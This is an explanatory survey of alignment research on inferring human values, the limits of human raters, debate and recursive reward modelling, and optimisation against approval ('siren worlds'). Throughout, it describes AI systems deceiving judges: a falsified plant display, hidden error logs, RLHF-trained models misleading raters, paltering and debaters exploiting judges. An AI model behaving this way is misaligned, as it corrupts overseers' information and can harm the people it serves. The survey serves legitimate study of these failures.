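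But the formula assumes that mistakes are random, and the operator's wasn't. If the operator cares about the water, A is worth 10 and D is worth −10, so the formula gives D a probability of about 1 in 485 million. If the operator cares about the figures, A is worth 8 and D is worth 9, so the probability of D is 0.73. Suppose the AI began by thinking the first possibility a million times more likely than the second. After seeing the operator choose D once, it would favour the second by about 350 to 1, so the wrong assumption about mistakes would have made it confident that people don't care about the water.

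More data might not reveal the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that whenever a person has some chance of taking every available action, there is a reward function that makes the behaviour noisily rational. The method therefore always returns a reward function, even if the person doesn't choose in this way, and it need not be the person's actual reward.

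Even if the assumption about how people choose is correct, their behaviour does not determine a unique reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving, adjusted for delay, would not change what a noisily rational person does. This ambiguity matters less if the AI sees people in varied enough environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that, if the environments differ in the right way, what the AI has learned will carry over to a new one even though the reward is still partly unknown. The proof addresses ambiguity about the reward and doesn't show that the assumption about how people choose is true.

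*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on how errors in a model of human choice affect the reward function inferred from it. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong model of how people choose almost always leads to a wrong reward function. Hong and colleagues showed that when actions vary continuously, such as how far to open a valve, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

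One response is to describe people's errors more accurately. If the AI knows that the operator believes the display, it can interpret the choice of D as a choice of the clean water the display seems to show. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls a model of someone's beliefs complete if any two goals that would produce the same feedback also agree about the true outcomes. A complete model is enough because it leaves no ambiguity that matters. But the AI must already have the model, and a wrong one could mislead it in the same way as a wrong assumption about noise.

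A list of human errors may leave some out. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend a more general assumption called resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for instance, save people the effort of planning. An AI that assumes this would give more weight to decisions that people made after long thought, and would consider it unlikely that anyone consistently acts against their own goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. However, Armstrong and Mindermann object to the related idea that our biases were good uses of limited thought in our ancestors' environments, because it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's goals.

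Schwarzer and colleagues try to do without a model of human error. They collect examples of behaviour from tasks where the reward is known, then train a system to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. The examples can include poor attempts, or gestures that communicate a goal without achieving it. They prove that with enough data the method does as well as the information in the behaviour allows, provided people behave the same way in training and in use. The method came close to the best possible score on an existing test and worked well on simulated robot tasks such as reaching for a target.

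This method suits robots because an engineer can specify exactly how much reaching the target is worth. To apply it to the water plant, someone would need many cases where the operators' true values were already known, including some where the display misled the operators. The operators' own ratings could not supply those values, because the ratings are J, not V.

### Values that are not preferences

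All of these methods assume there is a reward or utility function to find. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a utility function is a poor definition of human values even before anyone tries to infer one, because it records which option a person picks but not why.

One of Sotala's examples is a test called Less Is More. A child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, knowing that they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway, so they get two. A model that reads their preferences directly from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Adults have similar conflicts, as when someone addicted to a drug wants it and also wants not to want it. Sotala adds that wanting something and liking it involve different processes in the brain, so people can crave things they don't enjoy.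 He thinks the things we both want and like should count for more.

The missing reasons matter most when circumstances change. American law traditionally gave landowners the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the decision seemed sensible because landowners lost little and everyone gained new ways to travel. An AI that knew only that people preferred landowners to own all the air above their land could not have worked out that the change was sensible. A powerful AI would create many new circumstances, so it would face this problem often.

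Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that people's preferences have gaps. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a prosperous one without political freedom. They may be unable to say which is better, yet not regard the two as equally good. A utility function gives each option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or make them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps.

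They propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health or honesty, then weighs those standards against one another as far as possible, and finally decides. An AI that learned the separate standards could notice when a person has no settled way to trade them off. The lack of a settled trade-off would make it harder to find the single best state. It might matter less for finding an acceptable one, because a person who can't rank two states may still be willing to accept both.

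These objections are stronger for some goals than for others. Few people, for example, have mixed feelings about drinking contaminated water. Neither proposal is yet a finished replacement for a utility function, either. Sotala suggests a preliminary definition of values as concepts built from past situations that people found rewarding, together with the feelings attached to them. Someone would still have to show how to infer such concepts from evidence without running into the problem of telling a person's goals from their mistakes.

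### Finding what people's words refer to

Even if everyone agrees that contaminated water is bad, the AI must still identify contaminated water in its own model of the world. This is the ontology identification problem, which Peter de Blanc introduced in 2011. In the diamond example, the AI could no longer identify carbon atoms when its model of physics changed. Soares says it should ideally realise that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms its programmers meant.

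One way to do this is to translate from the new model into the old one. For each state in the new model, the translation gives the probability of each description in the old model, and the AI averages the old ratings, weighted by those probabilities. At the water plant, the old model might include only three kinds of water, while the new one lists the concentrations of a thousand substances. If the translation gives a certain mixture a 90% chance of counting as clean and a 10% chance of counting as contaminated, the mixture's rating is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

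The arithmetic is simple, but the AI needs a way to find the right translation. Chemistry provides a good translation for diamond. But the new model may include a substance that nobody had heard of when people made their judgements. The old model can't represent that substance, so the old ratings don't show whether water containing it is clean. Soares thinks studying models with several levels may lead to progress, since people rarely think about the things they care about in terms of atoms. An AI with such a model could perhaps keep its concept of diamond while its account of physics changed.

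An AI can also pick the wrong referent without any change of model. Soares calls this an unforeseen induction, and illustrates it with a parable about a program trained to recognise tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program learned to recognise dull light instead. It passed its tests because the test photographs came from the same two days, but it failed on new photographs.

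The same mistake can happen in value learning. If people label scenes of happy humans as good and scenes of suffering as bad, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things should say they are happy. Nobody would think to rule this out by including a mechanical doll that imitates happiness and labelling it worthless. The labels at the water plant that fit both the water and the display also lack an example that separates the two.

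Soares would like the AI to notice such gaps and ask about them, which he calls ambiguity identification. Choosing what to ask is difficult because, in a large model, countless features never varied in the training data, and the AI does not know which ones people care about. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns for a week and differences in elevation for another, and whose programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether the human-shaped things need brains. He suggests studying how people learn concepts from only a few examples, since people seem to know which differences are worth asking about.

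In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that these difficulties have a common source, which is that people's values are mostly about latent variables, things they infer rather than observe directly. We see light and hear sound, but we care about trees, cars and other people, and about how they really are. Someone whose friend is missing wants the friend to be alive and well, even if they never learn what happened.

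Even if a person were perfectly rational, an AI could not work out their values from their choices, because choices depend only on what the person believes and can affect. Most of us care at least a little about people whose lives we will never influence, but nothing we do can show how much. Asking us to rank pictures of possible worlds does not solve this. Wentworth imagines two worlds that are identical except that one contains a genocide in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show the genocide, we will rank the worlds equally. If some pictures show news reports of mass graves and we rank those worlds low, the AI may conclude that we object to the reports rather than the genocide.

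The latent variables also belong to the person's model of the world, which may be mistaken and may include things that don't exist. In the nineteenth century, many people blamed cholera on miasma, a kind of bad air. Suppose one of them asked an AI to rid their town of miasma. If the AI used that person's model, it would clear away the smells and leave the bacteria in the water. It would find nothing corresponding to miasma in its own model, and so would have no instruction to follow. Most of us would want it to clean the water, but that answer depends on our view of what the person was ultimately worried about.

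Wentworth doesn't think every case is like this. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and an alien with a very different model of the world could discover it, because studying one tree helps to predict others. He asks for a way to tell when a human concept corresponds to something real, and to what. One commenter replies that researchers should not impose a general answer from outside. People have often found that something they valued did not exist, and they have views about how to adjust. The commenter wants the AI to learn how people would want it to handle such cases. But this answer also depends on people's values, so it isn't a starting point that avoids the first problem.

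### Language models that state human judgements

Much of this literature predates language models that can discuss ethics in ordinary words. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that these models had changed the situation. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, gave sensible answers when he asked it about the value of different outcomes, and it generally did what he meant, not just what he literally said. He concluded that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, at least in text, and he expected later models to do better.

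Barnett was addressing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky had argued that it would be hard to specify a function that captures human values. He argued that designers can read GPT-4's judgements in its output, so they could use those judgements as the function. He did not accuse Soares and Yudkowsky of believing that an AI would fail to understand people, nor did he claim that the problem was completely solved or that GPT-4 itself cares about human values.

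His argument weakens some of the difficulties above. A model trained on human writing has many examples of how people use words such as "happy" and "contaminated", and it does not need to be told whether people care more about brains than about wind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise think that language models may have learned roughly what many evaluative concepts mean. But they add that in 2024 these models still had trouble reasoning with concepts built from other concepts, and that on their own they would be poor models of people.

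A language model rates descriptions, however, while an AI that runs a water plant has to rate states. The model will presumably call a state unacceptable if it is told that the water is contaminated and the display is false, but it has no basis for doing so if it receives only the figures from the display. Something must translate the AI's prediction into words and choose which of its thousands of details to mention. Barnett's proposal leaves this translation step unsolved, and the pointers problem arises there.

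Critics also disputed the standard of success. One argued that a short program that phones a random stranger and asks what is good would also give human-level answers without solving the problem. Another participant thought that by human values Barnett meant the answers people give when asked, while his critics meant what people would conclude after long reflection. These are close to J and V, respectively, in the water plant example. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement, and thought that the institute's earlier essays had not demanded it. Whether human-level judgement is enough depends partly on what the AI does with it, since a small error that matters little in a conversation may matter a great deal when the AI searches through millions of plans.

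The most common reply was Soares's earlier point that knowing what people want is different from being guided by it. Barnett accepted the distinction in his essay. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he went further and called it more plausible that GPT-4's training had generalised well, as one might expect of a person who behaved similarly, than that GPT-4 merely predicts human morality.

To test this, researchers need situations in which the two possibilities lead to different actions. They could ask a model whether D is acceptable, then put the model in control of a simulated plant where D is the easiest way to reach a target. If it answers that D is unacceptable but brings D about anyway, its stated judgement does not control its actions. If it avoids D, that is some evidence that its judgement does control them, but it might avoid D only because it predicts that someone will check the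 water.

Like the AI that watched the plant's operator, the researchers have to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the limits of such inferences in new situations. An observer may be unable to tell which of several models of the world an agent is using, and those models may lead it to act differently once circumstances change. In that case the observer can only narrow down what the agent might do.

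## What can human judges not assess, and how far can help go?

The AI at the water plant would give state D a 9 even if it predicted its judges' ratings perfectly, because the mistake is in the ratings. Judges make such mistakes even when nobody tries to fool them.

### Rating what can be seen

The judges see only the display, so they have to guess what the water is like. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this guess as a belief, which gives a probability to each state that could have produced what the judge saw. The judge's rating is then the average value of those states, weighted by their probabilities.

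Suppose the false display in D also copied the small blemishes of the accurate display in A. The two states would then look identical, and the judges would have to rate them the same. Their true values are 10 and −10, so any rating would be wrong by at least 10 points for one of them. If the judges thought there was a 10% chance that the display was false, they would rate both states 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 and wrongly accept D along with A. If they were more suspicious and thought the chance was 30%, they would rate both states 4 and wrongly reject the clean water in A along with D, because they still couldn't tell the two apart.

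Standard training assumes that judges saw the whole state, so the AI learns to value how things look to them. Lang and colleagues prove that this causes deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if no behaviour both looks best and is best. In deceptive inflation, the AI earns a higher rating by making the judges overestimate its results more than they otherwise would. In overjustification, the AI makes the judges underestimate its results less, but gets worse results by doing so. The proof assumes that a given state always looks the same.

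Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an AI that installs software while a judge reads the log. In one case, the AI can hide error messages, and it learns to do so if the judge doesn't suspect a hidden failure strongly enough. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a distrustful judge suspects that the AI skipped the installation. The AI then learns to print a long log that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither fault requires an intention to deceive, since training favours whatever earned higher ratings.

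An AI could try to correct for what the judges can't see, but even if it knew their beliefs exactly, their ratings might fit several sets of values. In the example above, the rating of 8 fits true values of 10 for A and −10 for D. It also fits values of 7 and 17, because 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 17 = 8. An AI that adopted the second pair would prefer the false display. The judges' low rating for C, where the display is accurate, is evidence that they dislike contaminated water. To apply this evidence to D, the AI must assume that a false display does not make contaminated water any better, which is sensible but does not follow from the ratings.

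Correcting for the judge's limited view sometimes works. In four small simulated tests, training with this correction produced the best behaviour three times, while ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the judge's choices had left the values ambiguous. They also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the AI's model of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the values it infers.

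### Differences that are easy to miss

Giving judges access to the whole state would not be enough either, because nobody could inspect all of it. A year of records from a water plant might contain millions of sensor readings, and the one that matters may look like the rest.

Some effects also appear too late for judges to rate them in time. Suppose the AI lines the pipes with a cheap coating that will start to release lead in ten years. The water is clean today and the display is accurate, so the judges have nothing to object to. If they wait ten years to give a rating, it will be correct, but the residents will already have drunk the lead. They could instead rate a forecast of the next ten years, but they would then depend on whoever made it.

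When people compare two options and split evenly, the Bradley-Terry formula treats the options as about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a comparison can be hard for two reasons. The options may really be close in value, or there may be a large difference that is hard to notice. Xing writes the log-odds that a judge picks the first option, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two choice probabilities, as

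log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the judge would find after careful thought, and β measures how much attention the judge gives to that difference. η is a pull towards one option for some other reason, such as its position on the page. Suppose η is zero. If Δ is 0.1 and β is 1, the log-odds are 0.1, and judges pick the better option about 52.5% of the time. The same is true if Δ is 10 and β is 0.01. We can estimate only the product of β and Δ from the labels, so collecting more of them won't show whether the judges are indifferent or have overlooked something important.

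Uneven attention can also put options in the wrong order. Suppose there are three plans for the water plant, with X the best, Y second and Z the worst. X's advantages are technical, so judges prefer it to each of the others only 60% of the time. The difference between Y and Z is obvious, so they prefer Y to Z 88% of the time. The majority is right in every comparison. But if people compare each pair equally often, Y wins 64% of its comparisons and X only 60%, so the Bradley-Terry formula ranks Y first. These percentages follow from an example that Xing gives.

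Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If one score per model could explain the votes, they would be consistent around every loop of models (such as A against B, B against C and C against A), apart from chance. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the pattern in the votes, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. It could reflect uneven attention, but Xing acknowledges that it could also come from pooling different people and questions.

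An experiment with 25 people gives stronger evidence that people differ. They judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and their sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of six. They also took longer when the bars were equally close (2.2 seconds on average) than when the difference was largest (1.4 seconds). Xing suggests recording how long judges take, because this gives information that their choices do not about the size of a difference. But judging angles is much simpler than judging the state of a town.

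People may also reject a good state because it would take too much work to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who accepts or rejects changes that an AI suggests. The user weighs the gain in value against a cost of evaluation, which grows with the distance between the proposed state and the current one. The probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−κ(gain − cost))

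where κ measures how decisively the user responds. Suppose the plant is in state B, κ is 1, and the cost is half the square of the distance. An overhaul that leads to state A gains 4 points, but at a distance of 3 it costs 4.5, so the judges accept it only 38% of the time. A small repair that gains 1 point at a distance of 1 costs 0.5, and they accept it 62% of the time.

An AI that took the rejection at face value would conclude that the judges don't want cleaner water. Zhu and colleagues designed a planner that considers both explanations and chooses proposals partly for what the response would reveal. They prove that, under mild conditions, the proposals that reveal most about evaluation costs are ones the user will probably reject. The planner did better than simpler methods when evaluation costs were the main obstacle, but Zhu and colleagues tested it only on simulated users.

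### Judgements that shift

The judges discussed so far have had settled standards but too little information. Human standards may also be less settled than a rating suggests. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the swapped-photograph experiment to the kind of judgement that developers collect to train language models. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers, chose the better one and explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus. The participant then saw the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

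This shows that asking judges for their reasons is a poor way to check whether a rating reflects a stable view. The original choices may still not have been arbitrary, since some explanations fitted the answer the person had actually chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about it. The participants were also reading unfamiliar text that mattered little to them.

Judges also disagree with one another. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the same answers only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wu also cites research in which preferences diverged in more than 30% of examples, mostly for systematic reasons. In other research Wu cites, simple changes to wording or display shifted people's choices. More ratings average out random errors but do not remove a bias that all the judges share.

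Averaging can also hide disagreement about values. If half the judges at the water plant rate B at 8 and the other half rate it at 4, the average is 6 and B passes the threshold of 5, even though half the judges would have rejected it. Counting the share of people who accept a state, as in the yes-or-no version of Hibbard's design, would reveal this split.

Standard checks may fail to detect bad labels. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the labels used to train reward models, one model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu reversed half of them, which left no information about preferences, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The model's scores for the picked answers still rose as the number of answers to choose from increased.

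### Experiments on misled raters

Training can also make ratings worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards that imitated human evaluation. People judged each model's work from before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

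After the models were trained, people approved of their work more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the question task and by 14.3 points in programming. But the work was hardly any more correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
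| Questions, reward learned from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters did not put in less effort. In programming, they spent slightly longer on each program after the models were trained and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some of these programs passed every test the raters thought of but failed many of the tests in the full set.

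In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results. They found that the passages used in training were cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models did not see the passages, so they could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the question task with full passages, a newer language model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and there was no longer any sign that the model was exploiting its reward.

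The missing passages don't fully explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but removed the passages again, the model learned little, yet it still did not exploit the reward as the original model had. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its prompts had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues' raters did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the size of that effect is a poor guide to ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues agree with the general claim that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

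*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. It measured four kinds of misleading language, including vague wording and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression), before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark about a marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language also became considerably more common.

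In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a judge who had read the whole passage carefully would have caught many of the mistakes. Several proposals therefore use AI systems to help judges with this kind of checking.

### Building better judges in stages

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems that people have already trained help them to evaluate the next one. It works as follows:

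1. People rate outcomes that they can assess unaided. A reward model learns from these ratings, and developers use it to train a first assistant.
2. The first assistant helps people rate outcomes on a harder task. Developers use these ratings to train a second assistant.
3. The second assistant helps people to evaluate a third, and so on.

At the water plant, the first assistant might search the sensor logs for unusual readings. People can judge its work by looking at the readings it picks out. With its help, they might then train a second assistant to predict which pipes will fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a related method, iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones.

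These methods rely on people finding it easier to check a result than to produce one. Many people who couldn't design a bridge can see that one has collapsed. Leike and colleagues assume that this holds for many of the tasks that matter, but they note that it may fail for yes-or-no questions such as "Is the water safe?" Either answer is easy to produce, and checking it may take as much work as finding the right one. They argue that the assumption holds if people also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

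One difficulty with this reply is that an explanation helps only if the judge can find the flaw in a bad one. In the question task of Wen and colleagues' experiment, the models had to give an argument with each answer, and their arguments for wrong answers were more convincing after training.

Recursion also requires each assistant to be reliable enough to help train the next. If the first assistant overlooks a certain kind of contamination, people will rate the second assistant's work without knowing about that contamination, and the second assistant may learn to overlook it too. Leike and colleagues call their proposal a research direction and say its success is not guaranteed.

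A simpler form of help is a critique. One AI system produces an answer, and another points out possible errors in it. The judge reads both and decides whether the objection is correct. A critic that has read a thousand pages of maintenance records can direct the judge to the one page that matters, which the judge can check in a minute.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate in areas where researchers could verify the answers. It found that debate helped a weaker judge only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

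### Debate

A critic may be wrong or dishonest, so Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that judges should also hear a reply. In their method, called debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question. They take turns arguing and attacking each other's claims, and then the judge picks a winner. If developers use debate in training, they reward the system that wins.

Suppose one debater says the town's water is clean, and the other says it is contaminated. The second points out that Tuesday's figures are identical to Monday's to the last decimal. The first replies that the display repeats the previous figures whenever a sensor restarts. The second says Tuesday's log records no restart. Although the judges can't inspect the whole plant, they can check the log for a restart.

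Debate assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. This can fail if a dishonest debater uses an obfuscated argument, which splits a false claim into so many steps that the honest debater knows one is wrong but cannot find it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a proof that a variant called prover-estimator debate deals with this problem by letting an honest debater win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The proof requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors about its steps don't overturn the conclusion. The paper adds that even honest debaters may pursue other aims, such as passing on information through what they write.

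Proofs of this kind assume a judge who decides the last small question correctly, so researchers have also tested debate on people. They often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges in several experiments were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the mistakes people made with a consultant happened because it obscured the relevant evidence.

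*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, and each had one true and one false answer. The experimenters arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

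Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but that difference could easily be chance. When several people's decisions were combined by weighted voting, accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real improvements, but guessing would give 50%, and individual judges still chose the false answer more than four times in ten. Carro and colleagues also asked some people a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could also be chance, so it is only weak evidence that what people learn from a debate carries over to other questions.

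Debate did not consistently help AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, correct judges in the minority switched to the wrong answer more often than incorrect judges switched to the right one. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern.

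People's existing beliefs also affect how much they benefit from help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. They were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one consultant, and the gain was larger for those with mainstream views. The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a consultant argued against what they already believed.

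Debate does not remove the effects of presentation on human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, either the side accusing the real culprit or its opponent used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, these devices moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

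The estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points), and none of the four devices had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues also discarded manipulated debates that swayed none of six AI judges, so the average effect may be higher than for rhetoric in general. The average combines debates in which the devices supported the right answer with debates in which they supported the wrong one, so it doesn't show whether they help false claims as much as true ones. This matters because a debater with a weak case may have more reason to use them.

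Training makes this danger more serious, because debaters can learn what works on a particular judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI system acts as the judge. Models trained with debate exploited flaws in their reward less often than models trained with ordinary RLAIF. But with current models, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Length limits of 150 words or fewer prevented this in the experiments. These limits would also make it harder for a critic to explain a subtle mistake, which is when a judge most needs help.

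### What assisted judges can assess

Help has worked most clearly when the judge could check the evidence but didn't know where to look. In several earlier experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and they helped by bringing out the relevant parts. Carro and colleagues report that when debaters had no such extra information, debate has not consistently beaten asking the judge directly. At the water plant, this kind of help could let judges assess a year of maintenance records or a complicated new dosing program by checking the parts in dispute, without reading all of it.

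Help is less useful when there's nothing to check. If the judges can see only the display, two debaters can argue indefinitely about whether its figures are real. One of them might suggest taking a sample from a tap, but then the sample would settle the matter rather than the argument. If the question is whether the water was clean last March and nobody kept a sample, the information may exist only in the AI system that ran the plant. Lang and colleagues say it would help if judges could question an AI about such facts. Researchers would have to get the AI to report the information it has and translate that into terms people use, and they haven't yet found a reliable way to do so.

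Forecasts are an intermediate case. A critic could point out that the manufacturer tested the pipe coating for only two years, and the judges could confirm it. They could then reject the coating because the evidence is too weak, even without knowing what will happen in the tenth year. For a change that nobody has tried, the judges would have no comparable record to examine.

Questions of value are harder to study, because nearly all these experiments used questions with known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that plausible or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when no objective answer exists. A debate could inform residents about the costs of softer water, but without an agreed answer, researchers could not measure whether it had improved the residents' judgement. The paper also cautions that its judge and the model it supervised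 were fairly similar systems, so the results may not apply to people who oversee an AI far more capable than they are.

Judges could refuse to accept any state they can't verify. At the water plant, this rule would exclude D, but also A and B, because the judges can't verify the water in those states either. The AI would have no acceptable state to aim for until the judges had a way to test the water.

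## What happens when an AI searches for states that judges approve?

If judges rate only a few possible states, they may never see one that looks good but isn't. An AI that searches through millions of states is far more likely to find one. If it aims for the highest rating it can find, it will choose a terrible state that judges rate as excellent over a good state that they rate as good.

### Worlds that pass inspection

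In 2014, Stuart Armstrong illustrated this danger with a thought experiment. People confine a hostile superintelligent AI and let it do nothing except design possible future worlds for them to inspect. If they approve of a design, that world comes about. The AI cannot lie about its designs, so it can do harm only through its choice of what to present. Armstrong expects it to design what he calls a siren world, which seems irresistibly attractive but hides enormous suffering.

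The hostile AI makes the example vivid, but the argument doesn't need it:

1. People inspect a world by certain criteria. These include their values, the places they would look first, the ways they would follow up a suspicion, and any tricks they have for finding out what is really going on.
2. The criteria are far simpler than a whole future world, so a great deal can vary without changing the result of the inspection.
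3. Unless the criteria already cover everything people care about, some terrible worlds will pass.
4. These worlds are among the possibilities whether or not anyone designs them, so a search through all possible worlds will find them.

One might reply that siren worlds should be rare, because it seems easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and also hide their misery. A wide search might therefore turn up many more good worlds than siren worlds.

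Armstrong argues that a search for the highest rating has a second problem. A good world contains many things that do nothing to impress an inspector. Happy people, for example, don't spend all their time showing that they are happy. In what Armstrong calls a marketing world, every detail serves to impress. The search selected this world for seeming good, so it may be bad in every other way, even if it hides nothing evil. Armstrong imagines a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after happy people who live independently, and the other controls human-like puppets. The second can make its puppets score higher on any scale of happiness that an outside observer uses.

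Extra checks don't remove this problem. If a world must pass an automated summary, a deeper automated test and a human inspection, the search will favour worlds that do best on all three.

At the water plant, an AI that maximises the judges' ratings J picks state D, which has a true value V of −10. If it instead picks at random among all four states, the average value is −1. Limiting the choice to states rated 5 or more leaves A, B and D, and raises the average to (10 + 6 − 10) / 3 = 2. A threshold of 7 leaves only A and D, with an average of 0. A moderate threshold therefore helps, but one as high as 8.5 does harm, because it leaves only D and lowers the value to −10.

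Even with an average of 2, there is a one-in-three chance of contaminated water, because only three states pass and one of them is a fraud. In a real search, the risk would depend on how common such states are.

### Is a high rating still evidence of quality?

Several people who discussed Armstrong's argument online objected that although the top-rated world may not be the best one, that doesn't make it worse than a random world that passes. People choose their criteria to track quality, so a higher rating should be evidence of a better world. One commenter pointed out that even if ratings were unrelated to quality among the acceptable worlds, choosing the top-rated one would be no worse on average than choosing at random.

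Armstrong replied that making a world seem good uses up resources. If people want apples and a search maximises bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised this mechanism. It applies only when looking good and being good compete for the same money or effort, so Armstrong's reply doesn't answer the objection in other cases.

We can make the disagreement more precise by writing a rating as J = V + E, where E is the judge's error. Suppose V and E are independent, both follow a normal distribution, and both average zero. The expected value of a state with rating j is then

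j × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. If the two variances are equal, a rating of 4 implies an expected value of 2, and a rating of 8 implies 4. If the errors have three times the variance of the values, a rating of 4 implies an expected value of only 1. The AI should expect to be disappointed, but the state with the highest rating is still its best choice. On these assumptions, the commenters are right.

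Large errors are extremely rare if errors follow a normal distribution, but much more common if they follow a heavy-tailed one, as returns on financial assets do. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose half of all plans are sound and worth 1, and the other half are poor and worth 0. The table shows how many times more likely a sound plan is than a poor one to reach a given rating.

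| Rating of at least | Normal errors (standard deviation 1) | Heavy-tailed errors (chance of exceeding x is 1/x²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 290 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 15,000 times | 1.2 times |

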